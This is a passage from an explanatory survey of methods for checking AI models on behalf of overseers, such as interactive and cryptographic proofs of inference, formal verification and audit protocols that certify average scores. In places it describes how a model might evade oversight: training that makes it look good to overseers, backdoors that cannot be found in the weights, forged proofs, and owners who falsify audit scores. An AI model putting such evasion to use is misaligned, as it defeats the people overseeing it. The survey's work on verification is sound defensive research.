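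The same approach fails for the 432-parameter network because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. The researchers worked out what some of its 16 hidden units do. One stores the largest positive number seen up to the step before last. They used what they learned to build a 22-unit network by hand that was 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's units were too densely connected to interpret this way, and the researchers couldn't turn what they understood into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. ARC says an estimate that matched sampling for this network would be a major breakthrough.

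Realistic inputs are another obstacle, because no formula describes the prompts that people send to a chatbot. ARC proposes learning the distribution of these prompts from examples while still analyzing the model mechanistically. It treats the two differently because training may have shaped the model to look good to its overseers, while nothing has shaped the prompts that way. ARC has done little concrete work on this yet.

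The method also requires a mathematical definition of failure. A program that detects failures can serve as this definition, and a developer can analyze it together with the model. The developer can't do the same with a lawyer's judgment, because it has no weights to read. In the running example, even if the developer knew exactly how often the model writes a certain kind of clause, they wouldn't know how often a lawyer would object to it.

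### Obfuscated weights

Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. ARC describes this as rewriting a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs reveal. If someone did this to a model's weights, reading them would tell an efficient observer no more than black-box access would. Cryptographers have also shown that whoever trains certain simple kinds of network can plant a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the finished weights would reveal. Adding a fast filter isn't a general solution either. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove under cryptographic assumptions that filters much faster than the model can't always recognize harmful prompts.

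ARC accepts that analyzing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, so it proposes watching the training process and recording each piece of structure as it appears, before anything can hide it. A training run may also have a much shorter description than the network it produces. For example, the rules of a few board games, a learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to reproduce AlphaZero, a network that learned by playing against itself.

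This remains a research plan. ARC acknowledges that it has no general way to identify or encode structure and doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example. It says continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign.

Even if the plan works, it requires access to the training run. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would need an explanation from the developer, and the matching sampling principle doesn't require that the estimator can check that explanation. A short proof may not exist if, for example, training tried many random networks and kept one with an unusually high average output. Someone who observed the process could report this but might have no concise way to prove it. ARC considers a version with verifiable explanations, in which the estimator's time limit is multiplied by the length of the parameters. For a model with a billion parameters,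 that allows at least a billion times as much computation as sampling, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

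## Proofs that a known computation was done correctly

Proving that one particular run was done correctly is much easier than proving how a model behaves on average, which a developer may have no short way to do. If every step is written down for both sides and someone who has carried out the computation will answer questions about it, the overseer can check the result with a small fraction of the work of redoing the computation, even if the party answering is dishonest.

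Computer scientists don't believe that every long computation has a written proof much shorter than the computation itself, according to course notes from MIT. In the mid-1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, proposed letting the verifier make random choices and question the prover, an exchange now called an interactive proof.

### The sum-check protocol

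The basic tool is the sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992. A client uses it to check the sum of a polynomial's values over all combinations of zeros and ones.

Take g(x, y, z) = 2xy + 3yz + 4xyz. Of the eight combinations, five give 0 and the others give 2, 3 and 9, so the sum is 14. Both sides calculate modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after division by 101. The server claims that the sum is 14, and the exchange goes as follows:

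1. The server leaves x open, adds up g over the four combinations of y and z, and sends the result, 8x + 3. The client checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to the claim: 3 + 11 = 14. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 10, for x. The line gives 83 there, so the server now has to defend 83.
2. With x fixed at 10, the server leaves y open, adds up over z, and sends 83y. The client checks that 0 + 83 = 83 and picks y = 7. The line gives 581, which is 76 modulo 101.
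3. With x and y fixed, the server sends 99z + 39. The client checks that 39 + 138 = 177, which is also 76. It picks z = 50, where the line gives 40.
4. The client computes g(10, 7, 50) itself. The result is 15,190, or 40 modulo 101, so the client accepts.

Suppose the server claims that the sum is 15. It can't send the true line, because 3 + 11 is not 15, so it sends a false one, say 9x + 3. At x = 10 this gives 93, while the true value is 83, so the server has to send false lines again, 93y instead of 83y and then 68z + 39 instead of 99z + 39. Each of these passes the client's addition check. But at z = 50 the last line gives 5 and the client's own calculation gives 40, so the client rejects the claim.

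The server's lie goes undetected only if a false line meets the true one at the number the client happens to pick. Two different lines meet at most once, so the chance is at most 1/101 in each round and 3/101 overall. In this example, the lie would have worked only if the client had picked 0 in one of the rounds. For n variables, *Sumcheck, MLEs and GKR* gives an error probability of about n/|F|, where |F| is how many numbers the client can choose from. With 30 variables and a prime near 2^61, that is less than one in 10^16. The sum then has more than a billion terms, but the client checks only 30 lines and computes g once. If variables appear squared or cubed, the server sends curves instead of lines, which can meet in a few more places, so the error probability is a few times larger.

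In the last step, the client must know g's value at a point like (10, 7, 50), which isn't one of the eight in the sum. A polynomial has a value there, but a lawyer's yes-or-no judgment doesn't, so checking work that depends on human judgment requires other methods.

### From one sum to a whole circuit

Most computations involve more than a single sum, but a programmer can write many of them as a circuit in which each layer adds or multiplies results from the layer before. Goldwasser and colleagues apply the sum-check protocol to such a circuit one layer at a time, starting from the output.

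For example, a circuit squares four inputs, adds the squares in pairs, and adds the two results. For the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4, the squares are 1, 4, 9 and 16, the pair sums are 5 and 25, and the output is 30.

Both sides treat a layer's values as points on a polynomial so that the client can avoid recomputing any layer. The pair sums lie on the line 5 + 20t, which is 5 at t = 0 and 25 at t = 1. The four squares lie on a polynomial in two variables, t for the pair and u for the position within it.

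The server claims that the output is 30 and sends the line 5 + 20t. The client checks that the line's values at t = 0 and t = 1 add up to 30 (5 + 25), then picks t = 7, where the line gives 145, or 44 modulo 101. Each pair sum adds two squares, so 44 must be the sum, modulo 101, of the squares' polynomial at u = 0 and u = 1 with t = 7. The server sends the line through those two values, 57 + 31u. The client checks that 57 + 88 = 145, then picks u = 3, where the line gives 150, or 49 modulo 101.

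The claim about the output is now a claim that the squares' polynomial equals 49 at the point (7, 3). That value is a weighted sum of the four squares, 12 × 1 − 18 × 4 − 14 × 9 + 21 × 16 = 150, which is 49 modulo 101. The weights depend only on the client's random numbers. Another sum-check reduces this claim to one about the value of the inputs' polynomial, 1 + 2t + u, at one random point. The client knows the inputs, so it can compute that value itself. If the server lies about the output, it must also lie about each layer in turn, ending with a false claim about the inputs, which the client can check.

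The wiring of this circuit follows a simple pattern, but in general a gate can take its inputs from any two gates in the layer below. The client has to evaluate a polynomial that encodes these connections. Thaler (2017), in *The GKR Protocol and Its Efficient Implementation*, notes that this takes little time for most circuits with a repeated structure, including those for matrix multiplication. For irregular circuits, Goldwasser and colleagues let the client do this evaluation in advance, before it knows the input. The preparation takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, and the client can use the result only once, because reusing it, even for a different input, would make the check unsound.

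### What each side pays

In earlier interactive proofs, the prover's work took too long to be practical. Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that every computation with a reasonable amount of memory has an interactive proof. But MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026) gives the prover's time as at least 2^(M log T) for a computation with T steps and M bits of memory. For 1,024 steps and 100 bits, that is 2^1000. Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol is called doubly efficient because the prover's time is only polynomial in the size of the circuit.

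For a circuit with S gates, d layers and n inputs, Thaler gives these costs, leaving out constant factors and assuming simple wiring:

| Party | Steps | With S = 10^9, d = 100 and n = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| Server, direct method | S³ | 10^27 |
| Server, improved method | S log S | 3 × 10^10 |
| Client | n + d log S | About 1 million |

In the improved method, by Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, the server does about 30 times as much computation as running the circuit takes, and the client does little more than read the input.

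The client saves work only if the circuit is shallow. If each of a billion steps needed the result of the one before, d would be a billion, and d log S would exceed the work of the computation itself. The protocol therefore suits work that many processors could do in parallel. A language model writes one token at a time, but the client already has the finished text, so it can ask for a proof that every token follows correctly from those before it, and the server can handle all the tokens in parallel.

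A bigger obstacle for language models is that the client's work grows with n, the size of the input, and the input includes the weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the client has to process 7 billion numbers, which is about as much work as generating one token. This is worthwhile for a text of 2,000 tokens but not for a single word. If the company keeps its weights secret, the client can't do this check at all.

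### Short proofs that depend on cryptography

Cryptography removes both obstacles but weakens the guarantee. The sum-check protocol has statistical soundness, which means a false claim fails with high probability, however much computing power the prover has. An argument has only computational soundness, which means a prover with enough computing power could get a false claim accepted, but nobody should be able to do this in a feasible amount of time. An argument is succinct if it is much shorter than the computation.

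Joe Kilian described the first succinct arguments in 1992. The server writes out a long proof in a special format, in which any false claim causes errors in so many places that a few random spot checks will probably find one. It then uses a hash function to turn each piece of the proof into a short fingerprint, and hashes the fingerprints in pairs until only one is left, which it sends to the client. The client picks a few random places in the proof, and the server reveals what the proof contains there, along with the fingerprints that connect those places to the fingerprint the client already has. To change its proof after learning which places the client picked, the server would have to find two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

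A company can use a fingerprint of this kind to commit to its weights without revealing them. The client then checks every answer against the same fingerprint without reading the weights.

Silvio Micali later removed the need for the client and server to exchange messages. In his version, a hash of everything the server has written so far replaces the client's random choices, so the server can write the whole proof at once and anyone can check it. The security proof treats the hash function as perfectly random, and Goldwasser and colleagues call it highly questionable whether any real function can replace a perfectly random one. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov described an attack on a widely studied argument based on the layer-by-layer protocol. Whatever hash function the designers choose, an attacker can build a circuit and a proof that passes the check even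 though the output it claims is false. The attack requires the attacker to design the circuit, so a client shouldn't let the server decide how to write it.

Cryptography can also remove the dependence on depth. Goldwasser and colleagues report that Kalai, Raz and Rothblum designed a two-message scheme for any polynomial-time computation, in which the verifier's work grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

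### Proving what a language model computed

For neural networks, the server does most of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a published proof system, on the model Llama-2-7B. The server needed 388.3 seconds to prove one run. The proof was 183 kilobytes, and the client checked it in 2.36 seconds.

A model of this size performs about 14 billion operations per token, so a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second can run it on a 2,000-token text in about 0.3 seconds. If the proof covers a text of that length, proving takes more than 1,000 times as long as running the model.

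Proving time grows more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, the proving work for a 512-token test took 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion, or about eight times as long for 104 times the parameters. Some of these figures are interpolated from smaller measurements. Checking the proof always took less than half a second.

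In the same measurements, proving the multiplications by the weights, which sum-check is well suited to, took only 4 to 6 seconds on four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Softmax, the step that turns attention scores into shares that add up to 1, took 56% to 64% of the proving time. It uses exponentials, which a circuit of additions and multiplications can't compute directly, and the model applies it to every pair of tokens.

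Splitting the proof can shorten the wait. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately, so many machines can work at once. The total time is then the time to run the model plus the time to prove the slowest layer. Each layer's proof is about 6.9 kilobytes for models up to 768 units wide, the width of the smallest version of GPT-2 (2019).

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a much faster protocol that checks less. The server commits to all the intermediate values of a run, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only those along one path through the network. The client checks them in 12.44 milliseconds, although the proof grows to about 3.4 megabytes. The client never sees the rest of the computation, so it can't detect an error that doesn't affect the path.

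In the running example, even zkLLM would be affordable. If each of the million answers needed one 388-second proof and the processor cost $2 an hour, each proof would cost 22 cents. The proof shows that a model with a certain fingerprint gave this output on this input. It doesn't show whether that model is the one evaluators tested or whether the output is good, so the $100,000 of expert judgments is still needed.

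The proof may not apply to the exact model that the company runs. Sum-check works with whole numbers modulo a prime, while language models normally calculate with rounded decimals. The server therefore has to convert the model to whole numbers, and the converted model may occasionally produce a different word from the original.

### When a good result can be defined exactly

When people can say exactly what a good result is, a formal proof can show that a program always produces one. A person or a model writes the required property in a formal language, and the proof derives it from the program's code by fixed logical rules. A small program called a kernel checks every step. The kernel needs no random numbers, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof.

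Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much work to write. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) estimates that the 2009 verification of the seL4 operating system kernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The company's model Claude wrote the proofs in a project with the verification company Theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, gives their total length as 180 million lines, which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

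The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library random data to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software converted each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure, and Claude then proved the statement. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

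The number of possible 64-megabyte inputs has more than 150 million digits. Three million clean test runs would still allow a failure rate of one in a million, while a proof rules out every crash it covers, however rare. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply only to 239 entry points into the libraries, running in a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. The property is also much weaker than the one proved for seL4. A library can satisfy it while returning wrong answers, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires.

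### The cost of finding a proof and the cost of checking it

Finding a proof can take great effort even when checking it is routine. Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took other mathematicians months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude spent 11 days writing a computer-checkable version in 13 million lines of the language Lean. Lean's kernel checks every line, so nobody has to read them to trust the result.

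People still have to read the statement being proved and everything the proof assumes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust: the specifications and a description of how the processor works. A reviewer therefore has to read about one line for every 250 that the kernel checks.

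Mistakes can still go unnoticed in those trusted lines. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to write, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Their employer sells verification services, but cryptographers have had the same experience with attacks found by AI. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reported two such attacks, one on the digital signature scheme HAWK and one on a weakened version of the cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to check, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys within a few hours. The AES result is a subtler speedup. A formal proof can help there, but experts often still have to check that the theorem matches the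 intended claim.

The kernel can also be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in Lean that made a bogus proof of the theorem appear correct. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A second, independently written checker offers some protection, and Anthropic ran its own proof of the theorem through one.

In the running example, formal methods help with the judgments that someone can turn into rules. A program can check that a contract defines every term it uses, but a lawyer still has to judge whether each definition covers the cases it should. If rules of this kind covered 4,000 of the 10,000 judgments, checking one answer would cost $60,000 instead of $100,000, plus the one-time cost of writing the rules and making sure they are right.

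### When the prover may be able to break the cryptography

Computational soundness depends on the prover being unable to solve certain mathematical problems. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics.

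Anthropic and OpenAI haven't named the encryption algorithms in which they say their models found flaws. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the statement doesn't make clear whether elliptic curves are affected. This matters for proofs of inference because many succinct arguments use elliptic curves to keep proofs short. Others, like Kilian's, need only a hash function, but their proofs are usually longer.

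A weakness in an argument's cryptography could let a server forge a proof that it ran one model when it ran another. The client wouldn't notice, because the forged proof would pass the same checks as an honest one. In ordinary outsourcing, the client can reasonably assume that a cloud company doesn't know of a secret weakness. That assumption is harder to defend when the prover is an advanced AI system or its developer, because AI systems have found such weaknesses and their developers are keeping the details secret.

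Replacing one cryptographic problem with another helps only if the new one is hard. HAWK's designers built it to withstand quantum computers, but an AI model found a way to weaken it. According to a blog passage that Willison (2026) quoted in July, this is a good time for AI to get better at breaking cryptography, because the move to new algorithms is still under way, unless AI undermines all the hard problems. If P equaled NP, for example, there would be an efficient way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint under any hash function, and Kilian's arguments would no longer be sound.

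The sum-check protocol and the layer-by-layer proofs would be unaffected, because their error bounds come from counting the points where two different polynomials can agree. An overseer who has the weights can use these proofs however capable the prover is, but must process all the weights and question the prover live, using random numbers the prover can't predict.

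## Letting the model's owner do most of an audit

In the layer-by-layer proofs, the client has to read the whole input. An auditor who wants to know how often a model fails can't do that, because the input would be a table of scores for every possible prompt, and in the running example each entry costs $100,000. Property testers don't read the whole input, but for some properties they still need a huge number of queries. Interactive proofs of proximity combine the two methods. The verifier makes a few queries to a large input and gets help from an untrusted prover who may know all of it.

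### Checking an input without reading it

The definition is the same as for a property tester, but with a prover added. An honest prover helps the verifier accept inputs that have the property, and the verifier must reject inputs that are ε-far from having it, whatever the prover does.

In *Interactive proofs of proximity* (2013), Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson proved that such proofs exist for every property in the class NC, which contains the problems that many processors can solve quickly in parallel. For an input of n bits, the verifier reads roughly √n bits of the input and exchanges roughly √n bits with the prover.

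The verifier can also make fewer queries in exchange for longer messages. In *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)*, Goldreich (2026) states the theorem with a parameter η, which can be any number up to ε. The verifier makes about 1/η queries and the prover sends about ηn bits, so the product is close to n. For an input of a million bits, this could mean 1,000 queries and 1,000 bits of messages, or 100 queries and 10,000 bits, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Under reasonable cryptographic assumptions, the product can't be much smaller than n for some properties in NC.

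The proof starts from the layer-by-layer protocol, which ends with a claim about the value of the input's polynomial at one random point. A verifier who makes few queries can't check that value, because the real input may differ in only a few bits from another string that gives the claimed value. The two sides therefore run on the order of ηn log n copies of the protocol at once. If the input is ε-far from the property, then very likely no string within distance η of the input gives all the claimed values.

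The verifier now only has to detect a difference in at least a fraction η of the input, which takes about 1/η queries. To do this, the prover and verifier repeatedly shrink the input by adding parts of it together with random weights. Once the result is short enough, the prover sends it, and the verifier checks random entries of it against the original input.

A prover can greatly reduce the number of queries. Without one, testing for polynomials whose degree is about half the number of possible inputs requires querying about half of those inputs, as in the example modulo 101. With about a million inputs, that is about 500,000 queries. Goldreich's version of the theorem reduces this to about 1,000, with messages of similar length, again ignoring slower-growing factors.

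### Certifying an average score

The most useful property for an audit is an average, which is simpler than a general computation. A model's accuracy is an average of scores, 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one, and its rate of harmful outputs is also an average. Couteau and colleagues study how an owner can prove a claim about such an average. The auditor should accept the claim if the true average is within ε_c of it and reject it if the true average is more than ε_f away. The difference g = ε_f − ε_c is the tolerance gap. An auditor working alone generally needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations, as with any estimate of a rate.

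In the simplest protocol, the owner does most of this work:

1. The auditor picks about 1/g² random inputs and sends them to the owner.
2. The owner runs the model on all of them, scores the outputs, and returns every score.
3. The auditor rejects the claim if the average of these scores is too far from it.
4. The auditor picks about 1/g of the inputs at random, evaluates them independently, and rejects the claim if any score differs from the owner's.

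Suppose the owner claims that 80% of the model's answers are acceptable, but the true figure is 79% or less. In a typical sample, at most 79.25% of the answers are acceptable. The auditor rejects any reported average below 79.75%, so to pass, the owner has to inflate the average by at least half a percentage point. Since each false score changes the total by at most 1, at least one score in 200 must be false. A random re-check therefore has at least a 1 in 200 chance of finding a false score, and 600 re-checks find at least one about 95% of the time.

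By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample needs about 295,000 inputs to be typical in this sense with 95% confidence. The formulas leave out constant factors, and at g = 1% they give about 10,000 evaluations for the owner and 100 for the auditor. At $100,000 per answer, those evaluations would cost the owner $1 billion and the auditor $10 million.

The protocol moves work to the owner without reducing the total. Couteau and colleagues consider this reasonable because the owner benefits from a favorable audit and usually has far more resources than an auditor.

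The owner can also avoid sending every score. They first state the total for the whole sample, then the totals for its two halves. The auditor checks that these add up, picks one half at random, and asks the owner to split it again, continuing until only one input is left to evaluate. For example, suppose the true scores are 1, 0, 1 and 0, but the owner claims a total of 3. The true total of each half is 1, so the owner has to inflate one half, say the first, to 2. If the auditor picks that half, the owner must claim that both of its scores are 1, and the auditor finds the lie if they pick the second input and evaluate it. The chance of this is 1/4, which equals the difference between the claimed and true averages.

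Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum had already designed proofs in which even the honest prover reads only a small part of the input (*Doubly Sub-linear Interactive Proofs of Proximity*). In their protocol for averages, the prover's work grew with the cube of 1/g. Couteau and colleagues reduced this to the square.

### How little work the two sides can do

Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor needs on the order of 1/g evaluations, and the auditor and owner together need on the order of 1/g². The auditor's bound holds for the same reason as in black-box testing. Changing the scores on a random set of inputs that makes up slightly more than a fraction g of the total can make a true claim false. A dishonest owner can answer as if nothing had changed, so the auditor can detect the change only by evaluating one of the changed inputs itself.

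The second bound holds because an auditor working alone could also play the honest owner's role. If the auditor and owner together needed far fewer than 1/g² evaluations, the lone auditor could check the average with equally few, which is impossible.

An honest owner can also fail the audit by chance if the sample is unrepresentative. For claims well away from 0 and 1, any protocol that always passes an honest owner requires the two sides to evaluate a fixed share of all possible inputs.

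The owner's help does little to rule out rare failures. If the owner claims that a model never fails, an auditor working alone needs only about 1/g runs to check the claim, by the rule of three. With the owner's help, the auditor still needs about 1/g runs, because a dishonest owner can deny every failure and the auditor has to find one.

### Real and generated test data

Sometimes the auditor has to collect inputs from the world, for example by recording conversations with users. The auditor still evaluates only about 1/g inputs but has to collect about 1/g². Couteau and colleagues prove that no protocol avoids collecting this many when the average is well away from 0 and 1.

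The proof treats the inputs as coin tosses and the score as the share of heads. Suppose the owner claims that a coin lands heads 50% of the time when the true figure is 52%. A dishonest owner can send exactly the messages that an honest owner of a fair coin would send, so the auditor can test the claim only with their own tosses, and they need thousands to tell the two coins apart. The protocol is still useful if collecting inputs takes little work compared with judging outputs, as it would for contracts that take 10,000 expert judgments each.

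If a public program generates the test inputs from random seeds, a short seed can define the whole sample. The owner then generates and evaluates every input, and the auditor generates only the ones they re-check, about 1/g of the sample.

Any number of auditors can share such a sample. The owner first fixes the model, the generator and the scoring rules, and then a public lottery result determines the seeds. The owner evaluates the sample once, and each auditor can then check the results with about 1/g evaluations. The auditors must choose their re-checks in secret, or the owner could falsify only the scores that nobody will check. The same sample can also support many criteria. Under Couteau and colleagues' formula, going from one criterion to 100 takes only 2.2 times as many inputs for the same confidence, although each criterion that needs human judgment adds grading work.

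However, the certificate covers only the generated inputs. If no event's probability differs by more than τ between generated and real inputs, a certified average can be off by up to a further τ on real inputs. Rates within small groups can be off by much more. For a group that makes up 5% of generated inputs, a τ of 1% guarantees only that the group's failure rate is within 50 percentage points of the certified one. Small groups also take more work to audit, unless the generator can produce examples from the group directly.

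Showing that generated inputs resemble real ones can take a huge number of samples, even with a prover's help. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier result that confirming that data are uniform over k possible values takes on the order of √k samples, however much the prover knows. For 10^470 possible prompts, that is about 10^235 samples. Canonne and colleagues show that proving that data are far from uniform takes only a constant number of samples.

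The difference comes from what a prover can demonstrate. An auditor can toss a coin in secret and then show the prover either a real sample or a uniformly random one. A prover who knows the data can usually tell which it is if the two distributions are far apart, but nobody can if they are nearly the same. Failing the test doesn't show that the distributions are alike, though, because a dishonest prover can fail on purpose.

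Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, study a weaker requirement, that two distributions give nearly the same average for every yes-or-no rule in a chosen class. Checking this to accuracy ε takes on the order of d/ε² samples, where d is the class's VC dimension, regardless of the number of possible inputs. This would suffice for an audit if the class contained the rule that decides whether the model's answer to an input is acceptable. For a large model and human graders, nobody knows how to describe such a class.

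### When the graders disagree

In the simplest protocol, one mismatched score is enough to fail the audit. This is reasonable when a program does the scoring, but two honest lawyers may disagree about a contract.

Couteau and colleagues therefore let the owner and auditor use different graders, each giving scores between 0 and 1. Their scores may differ by any amount on a share ρ of inputs and by at most γ on the rest. The average difference is then at most κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ, which the researchers call the mean mismatch. For yes-or-no scores that agree on the rest of the inputs, γ is 0 and κ equals ρ.

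The auditor now has to count disagreements instead of rejecting at the first one. If the owner is honest, the re-checks disagree at a rate of at most about κ. A claim that is wrong by more than g according to the owner's grader is wrong by more than g − κ according to the auditor's, so it causes disagreements at a rate of at least about g − κ. The auditor has to distinguish these two rates, which leaves a usable gap of g − 2κ. The owner then needs on the order of 1/(g − 2κ)² evaluations and the auditor g/(g − 2κ)². For g = 1%, leaving out constants, this gives:

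| Mean mismatch κ | Usable gap | Owner's evaluations | Auditor's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.2% | 0.6% | 28,000 | 280 |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | 250,000 | 2,500 |
| 0.5% | 0 | No guarantee | No guarantee |

In the running example, a mismatch of 0.2% raises the auditor's cost from $10 million to $28 million. The constants in the proof are much larger. With them, the auditor needs about 36,500 evaluations for an error probability of 5%, compared with about 205,000 when using Hoeffding's inequality without the owner's help.

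For yes-or-no scores, no protocol works if g is below 2κ, even with unlimited resources. Suppose κ is 0.5% and the auditor's grader accepts 80% of answers. The owner's grader might accept 80.5% or 79.5%, and the auditor can't find out which because they have no access to that grader. An owner whose grader accepts 79.5% can therefore behave exactly like one whose grader accepts 80.5%.

This is a serious restriction for human judgments. If two lawyers disagree about 5% of contracts, the gap must exceed 10 percentage points. At a gap of 12 points, ignoring constants, the auditor needs about 300 evaluations and the owner 2,500. Even then, the auditor may not notice that a claimed 80% is really 70%.

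If the graders score on a scale and their scores are usually close but rarely identical, the auditor can save work by ignoring differences of up to γ. In an example by Couteau and colleagues, with ρ = 0, γ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.21, this cuts the auditor's evaluations from about 2,100 to 100, leaving out constants.

### A fixed model, fresh inputs and an agreed score

The auditor has to know a limit on κ in advance, because the protocol doesn't check it. Both graders must also follow fixed rules. The theorem doesn't cover a grader who decides how strict to be after seeing which answers the auditor picked.

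The model has to stay the same too. An owner who could change it after seeing the test set could make it perform well on just those inputs. Couteau and colleagues suggest combining their protocols with cryptographic proofs, which could limit such cheating. A fingerprint of the weights, for instance, would let the auditor check that every answer came from the same model. An owner who later updates the model needs a new certificate.

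The test inputs must be new to the owner, so the auditor has to collect them after training has finished. Otherwise the owner could train the model on them, and a high score would be weak evidence of how the model behaves on other inputs.

The model's owner and the auditor have to agree on what the score measures before they choose the test set. A certificate of accuracy is only as reliable as the labels that define the right answers. A certificate of robustness covers the model's average performance over a distribution of input changes that the two sides chose, so an attacker may still find a change that makes the model fail.

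### Checking that a model is near the best in its class

A model with a certified accuracy of 85% may still be worse than one the owner could have trained. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC verification to check this. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct," the standard theoretical model of learning from examples.) The prover proposes a rule for labeling inputs, and the verifier should accept it only if its error rate is within ε of the lowest error rate in a given class of rules. Both can draw labeled examples, but the verifier should need fewer than learning such a rule would take.

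Goldwasser and colleagues point out that proving the owner ran the training program correctly isn't enough, because the training data may have been poor or the training may have got stuck at a bad solution.

If the class is known to contain a perfect rule, the verifier only has to measure the proposed rule's error rate. The number of examples this takes doesn't depend on the class, while the number needed to learn a rule grows with the class's VC dimension. Without a perfect rule, an error rate of 15% could be excellent or poor, so the prover has to show that no rule in the class does much better.

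For some classes, the prover can show this with a short certificate. Suppose a bank predicts that applicants will repay a loan if their income is above some cutoff. The prover points out that 10% of applicants earn less than $30,000 and repay, while another 10% earn more than $50,000 and default. A cutoff below $30,000 is wrong about everyone in the second group, and any other cutoff is wrong about everyone in the first, so every cutoff is wrong about at least 10% of applicants. The verifier can confirm the sizes of the two groups with a modest sample, and then knows that an error rate of 15% is within five percentage points of the best.

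Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to rules with d separate cutoffs, one for each of d groups of applicants. Learning such a rule takes on the order of d examples. Checking the prover's certificates takes about √d examples, but it guarantees only that the error rate is at most about twice the best possible rate.

The saving can't be much larger in general. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) proves that for every class of VC dimension d, a verifier that must handle every possible distribution needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples, while learning takes on the order of d/ε². Ignoring constants, with d = 10,000 and ε = 5%, checking takes at least 40,000 examples and learning takes 4 million.

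To see why, suppose the class can label d inputs in every possible way. If the labels are fair coin tosses, every rule is wrong half the time, but if each input's label is slightly biased in its own direction, some rule does better. To detect the bias, the verifier has to see some inputs more than once, which starts to happen after about √d draws if the inputs are equally likely. The prover can't replace this evidence, because a dishonest prover can always pretend that the labels are fair coin tosses.

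Mutreja and Shafer give a protocol that needs about √d examples for rules that output yes on up to d separate intervals of a line. For some other classes of rules, a prover hardly helps. Goldwasser and colleagues construct one for which checking takes about as many examples as learning, if the verifier must end up with a rule from the class.

A prover can also help by using a kind of access that the verifier lacks. For example, learning a function that is a weighted sum of a few parities is feasible for someone who can choose the inputs, but researchers believe it takes too much computation from random examples alone. In a protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, the prover queries the function on inputs the verifier picks, including some whose answers the verifier already has from its own random examples. The prover doesn't know which answers the verifier can check, so it risks being caught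 whenever it lies.

For large neural networks, nobody knows how good the best possible network would be. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define a weaker guarantee, that a result is nearly as good as a particular algorithm would achieve on average. Checking this guarantee can take far fewer examples than running the algorithm. Suppose an analyst asks a million yes-or-no questions about a population, choosing each one based on earlier answers. The number of examples needed to answer them all accurately grows with the square root of the number of questions, and the square root of a million is 1,000. Once the questions and answers are fixed, the number of fresh examples needed to check them grows only with the natural logarithm of the number of questions, which is about 14.

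## Debate: using a second model to find the step worth checking

With the owner's help, an auditor can certify a model's average score after evaluating only a few answers. In the running example, though, each evaluation still takes 10,000 expert judgments and costs $100,000. To reduce that cost, the overseer needs a way to accept an answer after making only a few of those judgments. In a debate, a second model looks for a mistake in the first model's work, and a person judges only the step where the two models disagree.

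### Why human judgment needs a different kind of proof

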